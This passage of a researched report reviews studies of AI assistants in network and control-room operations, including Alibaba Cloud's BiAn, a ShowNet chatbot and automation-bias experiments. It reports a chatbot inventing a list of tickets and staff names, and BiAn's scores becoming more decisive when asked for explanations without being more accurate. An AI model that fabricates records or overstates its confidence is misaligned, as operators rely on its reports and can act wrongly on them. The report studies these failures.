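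In a live incident, BiAn would also have had less information at the start. The report that the router had stopped responding came more than two minutes after the engineers' first notification. If BiAn had needed that report, it could have identified the router just under five minutes after the first alert. With the same time for confirmation and isolation, the incident would have lasted at least eight and a half minutes. That is less than half the actual time, but it excludes the time the engineers would have needed to read the list and decide whether to believe it.

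Most of the time saved would come from a shorter search for the fault. Without BiAn, operators choose a type of monitoring data, read the alerts, form a theory and fetch more data if the theory fails. With BiAn, they start from a ranked list of candidates and check the data behind the top ones. They read less, but they have to judge an explanation they didn't work out themselves, which takes a different skill from producing one.

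Two incidents show how operators work with BiAn. In one, two routers looked equally suspicious until BiAn took the connections between devices into account. The operators made extra measurements on the router it then ranked first and, within three minutes, found the cause, a faulty line card (a board that holds some of the router's ports). In the other, three devices had similar symptoms, but the alerts on one had started earlier. The operators checked BiAn's answer against the monitoring data, ruled out the other two devices, and found the cause in a minute and a half. Wang and colleagues chose these cases to show what BiAn does well, so the times are not typical.

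### How Alibaba Cloud measured the time saved

During BiAn's first ten months in service, the team compared it with a version of RCACopilot, an older language-model tool that gives only the general type of cause. Two "shadow operators" investigated every incident, one with each tool, while on-call operators stood ready. The team matched the shadow operators' experience as closely as it could and had them take turns with the tools. It measured how long each took from starting the investigation to identifying the cause and the faulty device.

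Operators with BiAn were 20.5% faster on average than those who worked fully by hand, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents, such as those that affect many devices or are hard to recover from. BiAn plausibly saves more time in large incidents because it takes about 30 seconds regardless of the number of alerts, while a person needs longer to read more of them. RCACopilot helped less because its users still had to go back to the monitoring data to find the device.

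Customers would notice a smaller improvement, because operators still need about two minutes to act after finding the cause. If finding the cause takes eight minutes by hand, cutting that time by 55.2% shortens the whole incident from ten minutes to about five and a half, or by 44%.

A more serious weakness of the design is that a shadow operator probably had fewer duties than the on-call engineers and was not responsible for the result, which could make BiAn look faster than it is. The log of the router incident shows on-call engineers informing the affected departments, holding status calls and bringing in colleagues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between individuals may have affected the times. They do not report how many incidents they compared or how often the shadow operators named the wrong device.

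They did test BiAn's own accuracy on 357 past incidents for which operators had agreed on the faulty device.

| Measure | BiAn | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty device ranked first | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| Faulty device in the top two | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Faulty device in the top three | 99.3% | 93.0% |

The older tool ranks devices by their number of alerts. This often works, so most of BiAn's advantage comes from a minority of difficult cases. When several devices tied for the most alerts, the older tool's accuracy fell to 70.5%, while BiAn's was 97.1%.

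In high-risk incidents, however, BiAn's accuracy fell below 90%, because several incidents often happened at once and their alerts got mixed up. BiAn therefore seems to save the most time in the incidents where its first choice is most often wrong. A ranked list reduces the danger if operators look beyond the first device, and Wang and colleagues observe that operators often review several of the top devices. The researchers also consider temporarily isolating the wrong device tolerable in most cases.

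### What the operators thought of BiAn's reasons

After incidents, experienced operators rated BiAn's explanations as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (1) or very helpful (2). Nearly all ratings were 1 or 2, even though the team had asked for strict, independent ratings and told operators that low ones were just as welcome. The average rating rose and fell over the months. Wang and colleagues think this is because operators expected more as BiAn improved.

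Operators often found an explanation useful even when BiAn had ranked the wrong device first, because it pointed to relevant alerts. Their ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether the explanation was correct. They also rated the explanations in reviews after the incident, when they knew the answer. An explanation that is partly right may be harder to use during an incident.

In another, more worrying test, the team found that asking the language model to explain its scores made the scores more decisive without making the model more accurate. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An operator who reads the gap between first and second place as a sign of reliability would then trust the list more, for no good reason. Wang and colleagues also warn that a correct ranking can come with a wrong explanation, and that this is hard to predict.

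The operators also influenced BiAn's interface, asking for bold headings in notifications, collapsible explanations, and the original alerts next to the model's account of them. BiAn runs inside the platform they already used on call, and most became proficient after a few real incidents. This may explain some of the difference from the grid tool ACAT, which did not fit its tester's way of working.

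### A chatbot for 105 engineers at ShowNet

Unlike BiAn, which does one job in a fixed order, the chatbot studied in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) let engineers ask anything. The study took place on ShowNet, a network that engineers build each year for the Interop Tokyo technology exhibition to connect exhibitors and visitors to the internet and demonstrate new equipment. In 2025, it had about 700 devices, with routers and switches from eight manufacturers.

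The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It could search ShowNet's design documents, operating guide and previous year's configuration files, and read the tickets in which the team recorded its tasks. It could also log in to routers and switches and run commands that show their current state. The researchers had switched off its ability to change device settings, so a bad command could not disrupt the network.

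Over two weeks, 105 engineers started 815 conversations and received 4,007 answers. They could rate an answer as positive if it helped or negative if it was faulty, for example because it contained false information. They rated 389 answers, 265 of them (68.1%) positively. The share of positive ratings varied with the task.

| Task | Rated answers | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the state of the network | 61 | 77.0% |
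| Explaining technology and commands | 84 | 70.2% |
| Analysing configurations | 161 | 68.9% |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7% |
| Managing tasks and tickets | 32 | 50.0% |

For a status check, the chatbot only has to run commands and summarise the output. For instance, when asked about the connections between the core routers and their neighbours, it correctly listed those that were down. This saves an engineer from logging in to each router and remembering each manufacturer's commands. Troubleshooting takes more steps, because someone has to form a theory, test it and try another if it fails. However, with so few ratings, the gap between 77.0% and 58.7% is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

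The chatbot ran 1,427 commands, and the devices rejected 213 of them (14.9%) because of syntax errors. The other 85.1% were valid, but not necessarily right for the question. In one case, an engineer asked for links that used a certain routing protocol and did not have the standard maximum packet size. The chatbot should have found the links that used the protocol and then looked up the maximum packet size for each. It tried to do both with one command, which produced nothing useful on some routers and an error on others.

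The chatbot reported that failure openly, but other errors were harder to spot. It assumed the wrong operating system for one series of Cisco routers and wrote settings in the wrong format. When an engineer asked for a certain organisation's tickets, it invented every ticket in the list, and the researchers could not find out why. When another engineer asked for staff names, which were not in the documents, it made those up too.

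### How much the ratings can show

The engineers rated only 9.7% of the answers, and their opinion of the other 3,618 is unknown. The share of cases in which the chatbot helped could be anywhere from 6.6%, if all the unrated answers were useless, to 96.9%, if all of them were helpful. Both extremes are implausible, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range. People may be more likely to rate an answer that solved a problem or annoyed them than one that was just adequate.

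The groups also differed in how often they rated answers. Members of the NOC, the experts who design and run ShowNet, rated 19% of the answers they received, compared with 8% for junior engineers and 6% for specialists from the equipment manufacturers. NOC members received about one in six of the answers but gave almost a third of the ratings, so their opinions carry extra weight in the overall result.

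A positive rating also doesn't prove that an answer was correct. Junior engineers rated 69.8% of their answers positively, almost the same as the experts' 71.2%, but they are less likely to notice a mistake that sounds plausible. Nakamura and Eguchi compare the overall positive rate of 68.1% with language models' scores of around 70% on tests of programming and tool use. Those tests check answers against known solutions, whereas the ShowNet engineers gave their opinions, so the similar percentages are probably a coincidence.

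The manufacturers' specialists were the least satisfied, with 43.8% positive ratings. The researchers had explained the chatbot to the other groups in person but had only given the specialists slides. Some specialists asked for things it could not do. One wanted to know which product a device name referred to, although the chatbot had no list of names and products. Lack of instruction may well be the reason for the low ratings, but it is also possible that a general chatbot has little to tell specialists who know their own products thoroughly. Thirty-two ratings are too few to determine the reason.

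GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Nakamura and Eguchi expected that models that reason before answering would handle device commands better, and newer models would probably make fewer of the errors in the study. The 68.1% reflects what engineers thought of a simple chatbot in mid-2025 and is not an estimate for 2026. Some failures would remain, because even a better model would need a list of products to identify which one a device name refers to.

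BiAn's results seem to depend less on the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and all five ranked the right device first in 93.2% to 95.7% of cases. The fixed procedure and the shortlist probably account for much of this accuracy.

### Experts and juniors used it differently

Junior engineers, mostly students and young staff on a training programme, started 506 of the 815 conversations. They used the chatbot mainly as a tutor. Explanations made up 44% of the topics they raised, and configuration analysis made up 35%. One junior pasted in part of a router's settings and asked for a careful explanation of how the router forwards data. In the study's longest exchange, a junior set up a new switch over 42 questions and answers, asking about one command after another.

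Status checks and troubleshooting together made up 37.9% of the experts' topics. The experts knew the network and had an idea of what the result of a check should look like, so they could delegate the tedious ones. GPT-4.1 itself sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

Junior engineers also ask the chatbot many questions that they would probably otherwise have asked a senior engineer. Answering them would have interrupted the senior engineer's work, but the senior engineer might have noticed that the junior had misunderstood something. The study did not measure how much time senior engineers saved, or whether juniors could do the same task alone afterwards.

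### How far the results apply to a public telecom network

Alibaba Cloud's network resembles a telecom company's backbone. It connects 87 data centres around the world, and operators on call face the same flood of alarms. But a data centre has a lot of spare equipment, which is one reason isolating the wrong device is usually tolerable there. If a village depends on a single mobile mast, taking the wrong device out of service can cut off every phone there, including for emergency calls.

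Telecom faults also cross more kinds of equipment. TM Forum explains that a single problem can set off alarms in the fibre, optical equipment, internet routers and the services that run over them, and that existing systems treat these alarms separately. BiAn depends on alerts that one company collected in one place and procedures it wrote for them over ten years. A telecom company with separate systems for each layer would have to do that work first. BiAn also does not handle link faults, so it could not diagnose a cut cable.

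ShowNet is closer to a telecom company in its mix of manufacturers, and its backbone used a routing method designed mainly for telecom networks, but it is much less typical in other respects. 828 engineers helped build a network of about 700 devices. For 11 of the 14 days, they were still preparing it for the exhibition, which probably explains why so many of the ratings were for configuration questions and so few for troubleshooting. An engineer on a night shift at a telecom company has fewer colleagues to ask, did not build the network recently and has customers waiting.

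Both studies also come from the teams that developed the tools, and neither followed the same engineers over months of work with and without AI. The finding that an assistant reduces the time spent reading alarms is the most likely to hold in a telecom company's NOC, because engineers there face the same overload. The 55.2% figure is much less likely to carry over, since it depends on Alibaba Cloud's alerts, its procedures and the operators who helped design BiAn.

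## Does AI support lighten the work and keep operators aware?

The time savings at Alibaba Cloud do not show how much mental effort the operators spent or how well they understood the network afterwards. There is little evidence on either point from live networks. GridOptions' workload score of zero, for instance, came from three operators doing easy tasks. The best evidence comes from simulators of chemical and nuclear plants. In the chemical-plant experiments, people with an AI adviser worked faster and found the task less demanding, but they scored lower on situation awareness.

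### How researchers measure workload and awareness

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report from the US nuclear regulator by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, lists its weaknesses. Ratings can be biased, and because people give them after the task, they do not show when the work was hardest. The questionnaire also treats attention as a single resource, although an operator whose eyes are busy with an alarm list may still be able to take a phone call.

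Researchers can test awareness directly by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions, then checking the answers against the simulator. They might ask a grid operator to name the most heavily loaded line and predict what would happen if it failed. But the pause interrupts the work, and nobody can pause a real grid. The answers also depend on memory, so an operator who knows where to look something up may score badly. In a variant called SPAM, researchers ask questions while the simulation continues, which avoids the pause but takes attention away from the task.

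Another method, SART, asks people to rate their own awareness. It combines their ratings of how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much they could supply:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose someone's ratings add up to 12 for understanding, 15 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 12 − (15 − 18) = 15. If an AI tool makes the task seem easier and the demand rating falls to 10, the score rises to 20, even though the person understands the situation no better. People also cannot report missing something they never noticed.

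Eye trackers record where people look and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and an operator can look at an alarm without understanding it. Response times are easy to take from a control system's logs, but they don't measure the quality of the response, since an operator can quickly take the wrong action.

Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, found that studies in such industries mostly rely on users' own perceptions and attitudes. Better measurement is possible, even in live control rooms. In the study *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, power-distribution controllers wore eye-tracking glasses and a near-infrared sensor while doing their normal work, for 20 minutes near the start of a shift and again towards the end. The sensor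 estimates brain activity from oxygen in the blood. A grid company could make the same measurements before and after introducing an AI tool.

### The experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an AI adviser in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants, split into four groups of 23, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral candidates and professors. After less than an hour of training, each worked alone on three faults lasting 15–18 minutes each.

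| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | on paper | no |
| 2 | yes | on paper | no |
| 3 | yes | on screen | no |
| 4 | yes | on screen | yes |

The first two faults concerned the methanol tank, which needs nitrogen to keep up its pressure as a pump draws the methanol out. In one, the automatic control failed and participants had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the other, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and turn down the pump. In the third and hardest fault, cooling failed, alarms flooded in, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the plant made the repair.

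The AI adviser combined two models. One estimates the probability of each possible fault from the plant's readings and recommends the action with the best expected result. Suppose the nitrogen flow has dropped, with a 90% probability that the controller has failed and a 10% probability that the valve has. Adjusting the flow by hand causes no loss if the controller is at fault but a loss of 100 if the valve is. Switching to the backup causes a loss of 20 either way. The expected losses are 10 and 20, so the model recommends adjusting by hand. If the flow stays low and the probability of a failed valve rises to 60%, the expected loss from adjusting by hand rises to 60, and the model recommends the backup.

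The other model, a neural network that learned by trial and error in the simulator, calculates the exact setting for a control. Participants saw this number only if it lay within a range that the probability model calculated. Otherwise they saw just the range.

### What coloured alarms achieved without AI

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found that colouring the alarms by priority made little difference in the two tank faults, which set off few alarms. In the alarm flood, however, group 2 made fewer errors than group 1, meaning that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm less often. Group 2 also kept the temperature under control for longer, although its settings were further from those in the procedure.

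The difference in errors is not strong evidence by itself. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time (p = 0.034), and the researchers ran 31 such tests on these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Seven were significant, so coloured alarms probably had some real effect. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had less effect. Participants responded faster to the first fault, but few other results differed.

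Marking alarms with three colours, a much simpler aid than AI, already helped in the hardest situation. A company that compares an AI assistant with an unsorted alarm list may therefore credit the AI with a benefit that colour-coding could have provided.

### What the AI adviser changed

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an AI adviser, 47 in all. Everyone had procedures on screen, to isolate the adviser's effect. Those with the adviser reacted and recovered faster on average, set the controls more accurately and reported less workload. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

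The adviser group scored lower on awareness by both SART and SPAM. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists increased situation awareness among the benefits. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) also reports better performance and less workload with the adviser, but it comes from the same research programme and so is not independent confirmation. It warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system.

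In the alarm flood, the adviser's advantages shrank as accuracy in the adviser group fell and reported workload rose. The recommended cooling temperature kept swinging, so participants had to change the setting constantly while also attending to alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the AI make such adjustments itself or leaving the situation to manual control, rather than having a person copy a rapidly changing number.

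Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, looked for bodily signs of lower workload in 41 of the participants. Pupils were smaller in the group with the adviser, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Pulse was also lower in that group, at about 74 beats a minute against 83 during the first fault, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance, as could the differences in skin temperature and sweating.

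The researchers interpreted the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load. This is plausible, but if pupil size tracked mental load well in this experiment, one would expect it to differ between the easy and hard faults, and it did not differ significantly. Pupils could also have been smaller because people were less engaged, or because the adviser's extra panel made the screen brighter.

The awareness scores are hard to compare because the groups got different questions at different times. Researchers asked participants without the adviser which alarm to check first and why it had gone off. The question list for the adviser group also covers what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The adviser group sometimes got its first question in the second minute, while many other participants got theirs around the sixth. The lower scores therefore only suggest a loss of awareness.

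### People who followed the AI closely

Within the adviser group, people whose settings stayed closer to the AI's recommendations recovered faster and scored higher on the SPAM questions. The group as a whole, however, showed lower awareness than people without the adviser. Both results are possible if some people used the adviser attentively while others hardly used it or used it without thinking.

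Abbas and colleagues also compared three pairs of participants. In each pair, one person used both the recommended steps and the exact settings, and the other relied on the steps alone, the procedures, or a mixture of the two.

| The close follower, compared with someone who used | Awareness | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| the AI's steps alone | higher | worse | higher |
| the procedures | higher | better | lower overall, but the AI felt like more of a burden |
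| the AI's steps and the procedures | higher | better | lower overall, but the AI felt like more of a burden |

The three pairs only partly support the general finding that operators who followed the AI closely had better awareness and performance but a higher workload. The close followers had higher awareness in all three pairs but performed better in only two. In those two, the extra workload came from using the AI, while the task as a whole felt easier.

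A sample of six is too small to settle the matter, and the correlations across the group do not show that following the AI caused the better results. Capable participants may have been good at both following the AI and running the plant. Because the SPAM questions for this group were partly about the AI's suggestion, people who paid attention to it would score higher even if they understood the plant no better. The recommendations were also close to ideal by design, so following them was bound to help, and participants did not have to detect bad advice.

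In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures and did not follow the AI at all. Some turned to it only when they were running out of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and gave up on the AI. Checking advice against a procedure is sensible, but it takes time, and here it could make the advice less useful.

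### What carries over to power and telecom

Running a formaldehyde plant differs from running a power or telecom network. The plant's operators deal with a fault that has already happened, and the procedure gives the right range for each control. A grid operator must also prepare for the loss of lines that are still working, and a network engineer may spend most of an incident finding the faulty device. Network operators also work in teams, for whole shifts, and with years of experience. The benefits may well be smaller for professionals, since of the six participants in the paired comparisons, the one with the most industry experience relied on the procedures and the one with the least relied on the AI.

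The one grid engineer who tried ACAT, by contrast, found it more work than help. He had to translate its advice into terms he knew, whereas the formaldehyde adviser gave short instructions that matched the participants' procedures. Whether AI lightens the work therefore seems to depend heavily on how much translating and checking it requires.

The effect sizes from the formaldehyde plant should not be applied to networks, but two observations probably do apply. The first is that alarm floods overwhelm people in all these control rooms. When a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, none of them managed it, and Alibaba Cloud's operators also slow down when too many alarms arrive at once. The second is that sorting alarms should help in any of these places, with or without AI.

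An operator can also carry out a correct instruction without working out why it is correct. In the experiment, this did no visible damage within 18 minutes, because each session ended after one fault. On a grid, the operator must then explain the action to a neighbouring company, hand over to the next shift and deal with whatever fails next, so a loss of awareness could matter a few hours later.

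### Does more automation do more harm when it fails?

Less effort and lower awareness fit a pattern that researchers had already described. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people did routine work better, and their workload fell, though less consistently. But they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

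The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. GridOptions and ACAT do this by proposing remedies, whereas BiAn only analyses information.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms and did not find it. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* questions whether findings from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex professional work. This is a serious objection to applying those findings to power grids and telecom networks, whose control rooms are more like a nuclear plant's than like a laboratory task.

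Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the nuclear study used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed awareness poorly and may have been too small to detect the effect. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off. These criticisms weaken the evidence against the effect but do not show that it occurs in real control rooms.

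Two simulator experiments by Watkins and colleagues also provide evidence on the supposed benefit. Participants worked as reactor operators in three-person crews and followed emergency procedures under two arrangements, "management by consent" and "management by exception", which correspond to human approval and human supervision.

Human supervision did not consistently reduce workload. Responses were faster in some situations, but participants sometimes reported more workload and time pressure, especially in the simpler tasks. This was probably because they had to keep up with the machine, whereas under human approval it waited for them. Brain and heart measurements also showed some effects that the questionnaires did not, so using NASA-TLX alone might have led to a different conclusion.

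Newer reviews have not settled the dispute. Mancuso et al. (2025) conclude that lower levels of automation support awareness but require more mental effort, though part of their evidence is the formaldehyde experiment. It is safer for a network company to assume that the trade-off exists, because a mistaken assumption would mean some extra training and testing, whereas ignoring a real trade-off could leave operators unprepared when a tool fails during an emergency. The company should be more sceptical of promised workload reductions, because they did not appear reliably in the nuclear simulator.

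The effect of automation also varied from person to person. Watkins and colleagues found that participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and performed less consistently, although average trust hardly differed between the two arrangements.

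## When do operators accept wrong advice?

The advice in the formaldehyde experiments was close to ideal, so participants rarely had a reason to reject it. Other researchers have planted errors in the advice. Many people accepted the wrong advice even after a warning that the system could be wrong, and some accepted it after looking at readings that contradicted it. Most of these participants were students and doctors, so nobody knows how often network operators would do the same.

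### Following a wrong instruction, missing a silent fault

Researchers call the two forms of automation bias commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (missing a problem because no warning came).

An operator makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. Suppose a grid tool recommends splitting a substation because its database shows a line in service that is out for maintenance. The control-room display shows the line as disconnected, but the operator follows the recommendation and overloads another line.

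The Canadian telecom company Rogers relied on a wrong automated risk assessment while upgrading its network in seven phases. It had first rated the project as high risk. According to the *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, published by Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, an algorithm reduced the rating to low for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had gone well. Staff therefore did not have to examine the change more closely, seek higher approval or test it in a laboratory. The change caused the outage of 8 July 2022. Staff were following company rules when they relied on the rating, so the fault was not simply one engineer's misplaced trust.

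Omission errors are harder to notice. NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids. Its *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness* (2018) describes an engineer who thought he or she was editing a study but changed the live system, disabling half the lists of failures that the software simulates to check the N-1 rule. No alarm went off, and the results still carried a valid time stamp. The grid company found out only when its regional coordinator called about one particular failure. In telecom, an operator who relies on BiAn's ranked list could make the same kind of error in the roughly 1% of incidents when the list omits the faulty device.

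In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on simulated flight tasks. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate. They thought the aid was about 82% reliable on average, when it was actually 94% reliable, so underestimating a system's reliability evidently does not stop people from following it.

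### The space-capsule experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined how people come to accept a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. They also had two side tasks, as a control-room operator would.

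One group of 14 participants worked without help, and three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told participants that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

| Help | Participants who got the final fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
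| Diagnosis and actions, which the aid carried out once the participant agreed | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids are small enough to be due to chance. But each aid made the final fault much more dangerous than it was with no help.

The aids still reduced the total number of errors. On the earlier faults, participants with an aid were right almost every time, while those without one were right 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, this comes to about 0.4 wrong diagnoses per person with an aid and 1.7 without. Automation bias can therefore occur even when average performance improves, and a company that looks only at the average will not see it.

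Of the 18 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept spending the same few seconds on each.

Manzey and colleagues tested this "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the aid that acts after a person agrees. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the participant had seen. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not checked all the readings. Four had opened all the readings but could not recall them correctly, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings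 contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

A log that shows an operator opening the right screens is thus weak evidence that the operator checked the advice.

### Why people stop checking

The second experiment also tested the effect of the aid's past performance. Half the participants saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Trust dropped sharply after the one failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Participants who had seen the failure also checked more thoroughly throughout, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group.

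A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more careless, though. Among those who had seen no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. But the sessions lasted hours, and operators use a tool for years. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review for the nuclear industry, Stein (2026) argues that people learn from a tool's long reliability that checking is usually unnecessary, until they treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. This is plausible, but the experiment does not directly support a gradual decline in checking.

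People also check and correct advice less when doing so takes more effort. In the first experiment, participants made 97.6% of the necessary checks when they only had to take two readings. The figure fell to 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Most of the skipped steps were in the group whose aid did everything after a click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

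A grid operator has to run a simulation to check a switching plan, and a network engineer may have to log in to several devices to check a diagnosis. Before AI helped them, reviewers at CAISO had about three and a half minutes for each outage request. If AI saves most of that time, they look at each request only briefly, which is harmless only if the AI's analysis also helps them find mistakes faster.

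Time pressure makes advice harder to check. An operator with 15 minutes to correct a voltage problem cannot easily use ten of them to test a recommendation. Stein lists time pressure and high workload among the classic reasons people rely on quick judgement. But neither is necessary, since people also accept wrong advice when they have plenty of time. Manzey and colleagues did not compare short and long deadlines, so their results cannot show how much more often operators would accept wrong advice in an emergency.

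Operators can miss some errors even when they check carefully, because the check uses the same faulty data as the advice. Control rooms depend on a state estimator, a program that calculates voltages and flows across the grid from the available measurements. Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a software problem that let a state estimator keep producing results from measurements that had stopped updating. If an AI tool bases its proposal on such results, and the operator tests the proposal in a simulator that uses the same results, the two will agree even if both are wrong. A phone call to the substation would be a better check. The company that had the software problem added alerts for measurements that have not changed for 15 minutes or an hour.

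Old documents can mislead a language model in the same way. In March 2026, Amazon confirmed that one recent incident on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Checking the advice against the same wiki would have confirmed it. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in several incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Neither side denies that the engineer acted on wrong advice, and the dispute is mainly about how many incidents involved AI and what to call the cause.

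### An adviser that is right 60% of the time

The aid in the space-capsule experiments almost never failed. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) also tested a much worse one. In the first test, 90 people recruited online played a spacecraft commander who decides, ten times, whether to land a probe on Mars. They studied charts of the planned descent and made a decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. There was no time limit, and the AI was always right. In the second test, with another 90 people, it was right only 60% of the time.

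Some participants received information about the landing conditions, such as dust storms, and others saw only the charts. When the AI was always right, both groups ended up agreeing with it in about 90% of cases. People without the extra information reached that rate by changing their minds more often, which was correct in this test.

In the second test, the AI failed in certain weather, and participants without the extra information could not see what the weather was. The more participants knew about the conditions, the less often they agreed with wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), but even the best-informed agreed with roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. That figure includes some wrong decisions that participants would have made without the AI.

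These participants were not operators, and each worked with only one version of the AI, so none of them saw a reliable AI get worse. The finding that people need to see the conditions under which a tool fails probably does apply to control rooms. If a tool makes mistakes on windy days with a particular line out of service, an operator who sees only its plan and predicted loadings cannot learn when to doubt it.

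### Doctors with planted errors

Most of the recent experiments with language models and professionals come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in mid-2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

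That average includes the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Because the comparison group had good advice rather than none, part of the gap comes from help that the first group did not get, and the trial cannot show how much worse those doctors did than they would have done without advice. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who also saw accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

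In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered a total of 736 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer from a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer.

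Doctors kept their own right answer far more often when they thought that no source supported the model's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought that one did (8 of 23). These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign citations at random, harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, an assistant that quotes a grid company's procedures could be most misleading when it quotes a real procedure that doesn't apply.

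Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Motivation or training may make people less likely to accept wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong advice on easy tasks 8.3% of the time,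 compared with 18.2% for members of the public.

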